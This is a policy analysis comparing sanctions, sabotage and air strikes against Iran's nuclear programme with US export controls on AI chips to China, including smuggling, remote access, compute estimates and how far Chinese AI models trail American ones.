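The best-known count of successful sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, whose third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more, which required at least 3 on both.

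| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Sanctions seem to work best when those imposing them demand little. The other differences in the table are too small to mean much given the number of episodes.

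The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes reported among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In his view, force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, the target had conceded nothing in eight, six did not count as economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. That cut the success rate from about 35% to about 4%.

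The gap arises mainly because Pape and Hufbauer's team asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, so he gave them no credit when military force also played a part. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions help, and Elliott replied that a measure can contribute to a result without producing it alone. An actor who has ruled out force should worry more about Pape's figure. But Pape counted political concessions and deliberately excluded economic warfare, which he defined as measures to weaken a country's military potential. A ban on chip sales could therefore slow a rival for decades and still fail his test because it won no political concessions.

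Both counts also leave out threats that worked. Suppose 100 governments consider starting a nuclear weapons programme, and 90 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions later stop one of them. A historian who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 10%, although the policy stopped 91 programmes out of 100. Counts of real sanctions have the same problem, because governments impose sanctions mostly on the targets least likely to give in.

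Nicholas Miller looked for this effect in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000. He found that after American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. The states that started anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose from sanctions, which seldom stopped them. The evidence comes from a small number of programmes, and a state that depends on American protection already has less need for its own bomb. Still, the explanation fits both the rarity of new programmes and the poor record of sanctions against existing ones.

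Iran was a poor target for such a threat because it had traded little with the United States since its 1979 revolution. A state already running a frontier AI programme would be a poor target too, since Miller's finding is about deterring states from starting one.

### Sanctions on Iran before 2015

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on the programme in December 2006, after Iran ignored a demand to stop enriching uranium. These restricted trade in nuclear and missile equipment and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the work. Sanctions on the wider economy did much more damage. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank with secondary sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Ordinary Iranians suffered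 much of the harm through inflation and lost jobs. The sanctions exempted medicine, but banks often refused to handle the payments for it.

Iran's programme kept growing, from about 3,000 installed centrifuges at the end of 2007 to about 19,000 by late 2013. Most were an old and inefficient model, and Iran was slow to introduce better ones, partly because it struggled to buy specialised materials. A UN panel of experts monitoring the sanctions concluded in 2011 that they were slowing Iran's purchases, and therefore its programme, but had not changed its leaders' minds about enrichment. The panel did not say how long the delay was, and no later estimate is generally accepted.

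Sanctions may have mattered more by giving Iran a reason to bargain. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to get them lifted, and within months Iran accepted an interim deal that halted its most worrying enrichment. But American and Iranian officials had begun secret talks in Oman before that election, and in those talks the United States signalled that it could accept some enrichment in Iran, which it had long refused to do. Both sides therefore made concessions, and it is hard to say which side the pressure had moved further.

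### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran moved about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, leaving 6,104 installed. It got rid of about 98% of its enriched uranium, mostly by shipping it to Russia, and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67%, for 15 years. It also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Inspectors gained access to the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

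The American government estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Critics objected that many of the restrictions would expire after 10 or 15 years, that Iran kept its know-how and could keep developing better centrifuges within limits, and that it could spend its recovered income on missiles and allied militias. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the nuclear terms.

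In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored its sanctions. European governments stayed in, but secondary sanctions deterred their companies from doing business with Iran, and the country's oil exports soon fell below their 2013 level. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on the size and enrichment of its stockpile. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. Berenji (2025) pointed out in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* that Iran used these years to rebuild its equipment and expand its workforce, which made the programme much harder to destroy.

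In January 2021 Antony Blinken, about to become US secretary of state, put the breakout time at three or four months, about what it had been before the deal. By that rough measure, Iran made no net progress for five years. Some of that delay depended on Iran's decision to wait and see for a year after the Americans left the deal, and its engineers learned more about advanced centrifuges in the meantime. Even so, few estimates of the delay from the violent methods come close to five years.

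The second round of American sanctions was at least as severe as the first, yet the programme advanced faster than ever under it. Severity therefore cannot explain why Iran accepted limits in 2015. At that time Iran could expect relief if it complied, but after 2018 it had lost that relief despite complying.

### Stuxnet and later sabotage

The malicious software Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind it, but neither government has admitted responsibility. IAEA records show that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time, and analysts generally attribute many of those failures to Stuxnet.

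Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of serious harm was circumstantial, and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period when Stuxnet was said to be crippling it. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

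A simple calculation supports the sceptics. If Iran lost a ninth of its centrifuges and took a year to replace them, it lost a ninth of a year's production, or about six weeks. A delay of 18 months would mean that Stuxnet did most of its damage indirectly, for instance by making engineers distrust their instruments and run the plant more cautiously, or by using up scarce materials for replacements. Both effects are plausible, but outsiders can't measure them. The officials who gave the 18-month figure had approved or run the operation.

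Later sabotage drew a clearer response. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and a blackout there in April 2021 damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that restoring production after the blackout could take at least nine months. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and by the end of the week it was doing so with a small number of centrifuges. Iran lost some enrichment output but ended up closer to weapons-grade uranium.

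### Killings of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists connected with the nuclear programme. They wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western intelligence agencies believed had led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Israel was responsible for the attacks, according to most accounts.

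No public estimate of the resulting delay deserves much confidence. Enrichment grew quickly during the first group of killings, though some of the victims worked on other things. By numbers alone, five deaths would matter as little as the five or so defections the CIA had secured by 2007. But the killers presumably chose people who were hard to replace, and fear may have kept others from joining the programme. The same fear helped American recruiters, who could also get information from the scientists they recruited, which killing them would not provide.

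The killing of Fakhrizadeh had a harmful effect that is easier to trace. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered 20% enrichment and, unless sanctions relief came soon, an end to the extra inspections agreed in 2015. Hardliners had already wanted such a law, but the killing led parliament to pass it over the objections of Rouhani's government. Iran cut back the inspections in February 2021. Zimmt and Hayman (2025), in *Between A Nuclear Agreement and Active Containment*, a paper for an Israeli security institute, noted that since that month the IAEA had been unable to monitor how many centrifuges Iran makes or where it keeps them.

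Israel killed more than ten further scientists in June 2025. Zimmt and Hayman thought this had significantly reduced Iran's expertise in fields relevant to weapons. They thought Iran probably had people who could take over, but with less experience. They expected the deaths to deter some recruits, though loyalty to the state might still attract others. The earlier assassinations may be a poor guide to the effect of these killings, because killing so many specialists within days leaves colleagues less time to pass on tacit knowledge than killing one every few months. Israel also bombed buildings linked to weapons research during the same days, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate the killings' effect.

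### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran, and American bombers joined on 22 June. Zimmt and Hayman reported that the attacks destroyed about 15,000 centrifuges at Natanz, badly damaged the underground plant at Fordow and probably disabled the Isfahan plant that prepared uranium for enrichment.

Estimates of the delay ranged from months to many years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in a leaked preliminary assessment. The Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years, the CIA's director said years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. By September, Berenji put the range at several months to a few years at best.

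The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges takes years, but making one bomb requires far fewer centrifuges. Just before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and enriching natural uranium that far takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Zimmt and Hayman estimated that Iran would need one to two years to become a threshold state again, able to produce weapons-grade uranium within two weeks of deciding to. But they also thought that a secret site with 100 to 200 advanced centrifuges could finish the enrichment in several weeks, and that Iran still had at least several hundred centrifuges. Turning the enriched uranium into metal might take some months more. Making a warhead that fits on a missile would take longest, and they could not tell how much the strikes had disrupted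 that work.

Almost everything therefore depends on the stockpile. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. On those figures, even the share at Natanz would be enough for nearly two bombs after further enrichment. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so people could carry it out through a narrow tunnel. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach the material at Isfahan, though satellites watch the site closely.

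Enriched uranium, like a trained AI model, can survive the loss of the facility that produced it, but uranium at least can't be copied.

### Iraq after the strike of 1981

Berenji thought the attack might have made Iran's leaders want a bomb more, and so did Zimmt and Hayman. The closest precedent is Israel's air raid on Iraq on 7 June 1981, which destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said the raid had prevented another Holocaust, and for years it was the standard example of a successful preventive strike.

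Documents and interviews that became available after Saddam Hussein's fall weakened that view. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme in 1981, though its scientists had been drifting towards the ability to build a nuclear weapon, with uneven support from the leadership. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have watched it. After the attack, Saddam set up a secret programme and gave it far more money and staff. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, although former colleagues dispute many of his claims.

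Defenders of the strike can reasonably answer that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons for a future war with Israel, as Hal Brands and David Palkki showed from captured Iraqi records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011). Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder, and ten years later it still had no bomb. Braut-Hegghammer accepted that the strike pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but she also found that by 1991, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

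An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a half-hearted programme is 20 years from a bomb, and an attack destroys five years of work. At the old pace it now needs 25 years, but if the attack persuades the ruler to double the effort, it needs only twelve and a half. The attack on Iraq probably closed off its easiest route to a bomb and made it determined to follow a harder one, though nobody can say what Saddam would have ordered otherwise. The 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed ended the programme. The inspectors found and dismantled large facilities that the wartime bombing had missed because nobody outside Iraq had known of them.

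Unlike Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, Iran's in 2025 was already large and well funded, so an attack could not multiply the effort many times over. But it could change the programme's purpose from keeping the option of a bomb to building one.

### The return of UN sanctions and the war of 2026

Britain, France and Germany responded to the loss of inspections by using the 2015 deal's snapback clause, which allowed any remaining member to bring back the old UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. They started the process in August 2025 and offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to restart inspections, but the three governments judged this inadequate. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran then abandoned its agreement with the IAEA.

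The extra effect of the UN sanctions is hard to isolate because American sanctions had already cut off most of Iran's trade. Iran's currency collapsed that December, and the government killed thousands of people to put down the huge protests that followed. None of this brought the inspectors back, and there was no sign that it slowed nuclear work. Governments can mistake economic damage, which is easy to see, for damage to the nuclear programme.

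The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. They also struck nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of the world's oil, and global fuel prices soared. After a ceasefire in April, the United States blockaded Iran by sea. A blockade is an economic measure, but warships enforce it, so it counts as force rather than as a sanction.

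In June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution would have helped, but mixing 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67% would have produced nearly nine tonnes, dozens of times what the 2015 deal had let Iran keep. A few days later, Vice President Vance said that Iran had agreed to readmit inspectors, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

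The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, before inspectors could return to the bombed sites. American intelligence analysts concluded that the renewed strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, officials told the Washington Post, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the United States was turning from sustained bombing to economic pressure by late August. By November the war had cost the Pentagon an estimated $48.3 billion, excluding the cost of the fuel crisis.

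Trump showed new interest in diplomacy after his party's heavy defeat in the midterm elections, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). But on 11 November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send its uranium abroad, although it had done so under the 2015 deal. Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked over the stockpile. In early December the American economic campaign and the crisis in the strait were continuing.

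Inspectors have not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the only Iranian facility they have inspected since then is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. IAEA guidelines call for checking uranium enriched to 60% every month, so by December the agency had missed about 17 checks in a row. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

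The agency is also looking for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to go there the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted.

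The strikes have slowed Iran, since they destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can say by how much. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the New York Times, as quoted by Ynet, that "the capability is largely still there". Nearly 18 months have passed since the first strikes, and Zimmt and Hayman estimated that Iran would need one to two years to regain threshold status. However, they assumed that Iran would decide to pursue a bomb and that nobody would interfere, and the 2026 war has since greatly disrupted the programme.

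### Undoing the damage

The measures differ in how easily their authors could stop and in how much Iran regained.

| Measure | Withdrawal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and banking sanctions | A president can waive American ones within days, but banks and investors return slowly | Oil exports regained roughly their old level within about a year of the relief in 2016 |
| Limits in the 2015 deal | Either side could leave, and the United States did | Breakout time was back to its old level about 18 months after Iran's first breach |
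| Stuxnet | The attackers could not recall the code, which had spread to computers in many countries | Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within about a year |
| Killings | The killers can stop, but the deaths are permanent | Iran appointed successors, probably less experienced ones |
| Air strikes | The attackers can stop, but Iran doubts that they will | Unknown, because no inspectors have seen the sites |

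An advantage of sanctions is that the countries imposing them can offer to lift them in exchange for concessions. In 2016 the United States and its partners unfroze Iranian funds and reopened markets to Iran only after inspectors had confirmed that centrifuges were in storage and enriched uranium had left the country. An attacker cannot undo the bombing of a plant, so all it can offer in exchange for inspections is sanctions relief, which it could have offered without bombing, or a promise not to bomb again.

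Iran now asks for something close to that promise. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and demanded that the agency keep its findings confidential. These may be pretexts, since a government hiding uranium would make the same complaints. But Iranian officials had already accused the agency of helping Iran's enemies prepare their attacks, and a list of rebuilt workshops would help someone planning air strikes as much as it would help inspectors.

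Without inspectors, an attacker also has trouble judging when to strike again. Berenji applied this to the Israeli idea of "mowing the grass", or bombing from time to time to keep an enemy weak. If Israel can't see how far the programme has recovered, it may attack unnecessarily or too late. Zimmt and Hayman wanted Israel to keep the option of further strikes, but they thought an agreement was probably the only way to restore inspections. They added that inspections would give Israel political and legal grounds for another attack if Iran then shut the inspectors out. That would probably make Iran less willing to accept inspections.

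Sanctions are easy to restore, which makes a promise to lift them less useful in bargaining. Iran gave up its uranium in 2015 for relief that lasted little more than two years, and the memorandum of June 2026 again offered only a waiver. A promise not to attack is even harder to believe, since Israel's strikes in June 2025 and the joint attack of February 2026 both began during a round of talks between American and Iranian negotiators.

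## US restrictions on AI chips for China

The United States restricts chip sales to China mainly to deny Chinese AI developers chips they cannot yet make well enough themselves, whereas it sanctioned Iran mainly to win concessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and has changed them nearly every year since. They are the largest attempt so far to slow a rival's frontier AI research without force. Their effect is hard to measure because Chinese companies have kept getting American computing power by buying weaker chips, smuggling better ones and renting others abroad.

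### Which chips and tools need a licence

Since 2023 BIS has rated chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. BIS also restricts some weaker chips with a high TPP per unit of area, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips that each fell just under the main limit.

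| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Status for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

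The United States can deny China advanced AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. For its most advanced chips, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC buys other essential tools from a handful of American and Japanese firms. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. If these companies refuse a customer, it cannot buy anything as good elsewhere.

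American law reaches suppliers outside the United States through foreign direct product rules, under which a product made abroad can need a US licence if American technology or software helped to make it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment, with the stated aim of impairing China's capacity to produce advanced chips. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

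Limits on chipmaking equipment matter as much as limits on chips, because China could otherwise buy the equipment and make its own chips. The 2022 rules therefore also covered equipment for advanced Chinese chip plants and barred Americans from working there without a licence.

### From the A800 to the H200

Under the first version of the rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought these chips under the rules by no longer considering connection speed. By then, Chinese developers had been able to buy near-equivalents of the best American chips for about a year. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that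 made it famous around the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The 2023 rule also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever their data centres were, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration replaced this rule with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, which left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore still needed a licence. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, BIS took about a year to issue guidance confirming that it did, and nobody knows how many chips such subsidiaries bought in the meantime. The guidance let them keep using the chips they already had.

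Another gap was in manufacturing. TSMC could not legally supply Huawei, China's leading chip designer, but in 2024 investigators found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips. An intermediary had apparently ordered them. In response, a January 2025 rule required chipmakers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise (BIS, 2026).

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but its very fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it could no longer sell. By August the administration had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged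 companies from buying the chip.

President Trump went much further in December 2025 by offering China the H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay American customers' orders. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has sold in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.

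Hardly any of this trade seems to have happened. In April, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). In November, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China although it held some licences. They also cited a Reuters report that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

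### The rule on remote access

A company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated renting out computing power as a service rather than an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad without defining that use as an export. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing this service. Those already serving Chinese customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to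 future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt.

Sources give different dates for the rule because it was announced, filed and published on different days. The press release from BIS (2026) is dated 15 November. The agency filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms the last two dates.

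"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer can still do useful work below that limit. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 760 chips would take about five months to do what 2,048 did in two. Current frontier models need far more computing power. The rule adds together the TPP of data centres that share work as one system, to stop customers from splitting a large job between sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check which of their sites count as linked.

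The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies can still ship to their own data centres there. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export system. The effort to slow China is therefore losing the United States some goodwill in these countries, whose data-centre industries had been using these chips to grow.

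One remaining gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The chips in these data centres never leave the country, so they are not exports. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS control remote access directly.

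### How much computing power Chinese companies have

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. They estimated that the catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive since the controls began. They also assigned each machine to the country where it stood, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

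The gap between individual companies can be wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Export controls explain only part of that gap, because both are young companies that could not have afforded to spend as much as Anthropic even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them. China's largest technology companies have more money. Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold in a year to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026).

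Kok and colleagues give two estimates of rented compute. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, thought overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected before the November rule that these data centres would supply the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If both are right, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s, including 2.3 million in China. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have raised the total by almost a fifth, so Beijing has itself denied Chinese developers a good deal of computing power.

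Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of networking and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the total could be equivalent to more H100s than that. On these figures, smuggling has given China about as much computing power as renting has.

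The public part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Many of these may be ordinary servers that need no licence. But those that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the price rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis argues that only AI hardware costs that much.

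That is good evidence of large-scale diversion, but it supports only part of the estimated total. SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If an AI chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that is about 220,000 chips, which would draw perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate presumably covers earlier years or rests on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier made a much lower estimate, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Both estimates could be right if smuggling grew quickly.

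### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. American models have held the top position since 2023, and Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with a range of four to fourteen months. Lohn also put the lag at about half a year.

Other figures seem to conflict with these, mostly because they measure something else. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap since January 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of Chinese and US models, although several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Stanford University's *AI Index* put the performance gap between the two countries at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*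 (2026), but a small performance gap can still take months to close. The German broadcaster DW reported in August that China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

A US government evaluation in May found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's model did worse on tests that were not public, which might mean that the company had tuned it for the public ones. But *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of the evaluation, includes the reasonable objection that outsiders could not check the private tests and that the US government had an interest in the result.

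All of these comparisons use models that companies have released or let others test. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April, so the lag in research may be longer than the measured one.

The usual measure of lag is also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A new chip restriction would show up first in the second measure, which is a forecast. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap between open and closed models was 8 points, so the frontier was rising by about 2 points a month. If Chinese developers were also 8 points behind and gained only 1.5 points a month, they would need more than five months to reach today's frontier. After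 a year, they would be 14 points, or seven months, behind the frontier at that point.

### Why the lag is shorter than the shortage suggests

OpenAI's compute has doubled every six months. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had about 20 months earlier. If compute alone determined progress, Chinese companies with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, but the average lag has been seven months. Part of the difference is that some Chinese companies have much more compute than MiniMax or Zhipu. Distillation and better use of chips probably account for much of the rest.

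Distillation lets a developer benefit from experiments it never ran, because a stronger model's answers reflect what its maker learned. It is also cheap. If the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $400,000. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations against Chinese developers. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid the practice. A bill introduced in the Senate that month might make it clearly illegal, but American courts would still have trouble enforcing it against a company in Shanghai. Developers' own defences are probably more useful. Leaked code showed, for example, that Anthropic had tried to corrupt models trained on its outputs.

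A developer still needs chips even if distillation succeeds. It has to train a capable model of its own before another model's answers help much, and it has to serve customers. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it can help a developer follow closely but not take the lead.

Chinese developers have become very good at getting more from each chip. For V3, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, activated only a small part of the model for each token, and wrote its own software to work around the H800's slow connections between chips. The controls encouraged at least the last of these. Efficiency can reduce the harm from having fewer chips, but it does not remove the disadvantage, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them on many more chips.

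Whether the controls have slowed China depends on what its developers would have done with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His statement is more credible because a founder who wanted to impress investors or officials might have said the opposite. The narrowing of China's lag since 2023 is poor evidence that the controls failed, because for most of that time Chinese companies were buying H800s and H20s, smuggling chips and renting them. It does show that controls with so many gaps did not stop Chinese developers from staying within about a year of the leader.

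### What Chinese companies expected in November 2026

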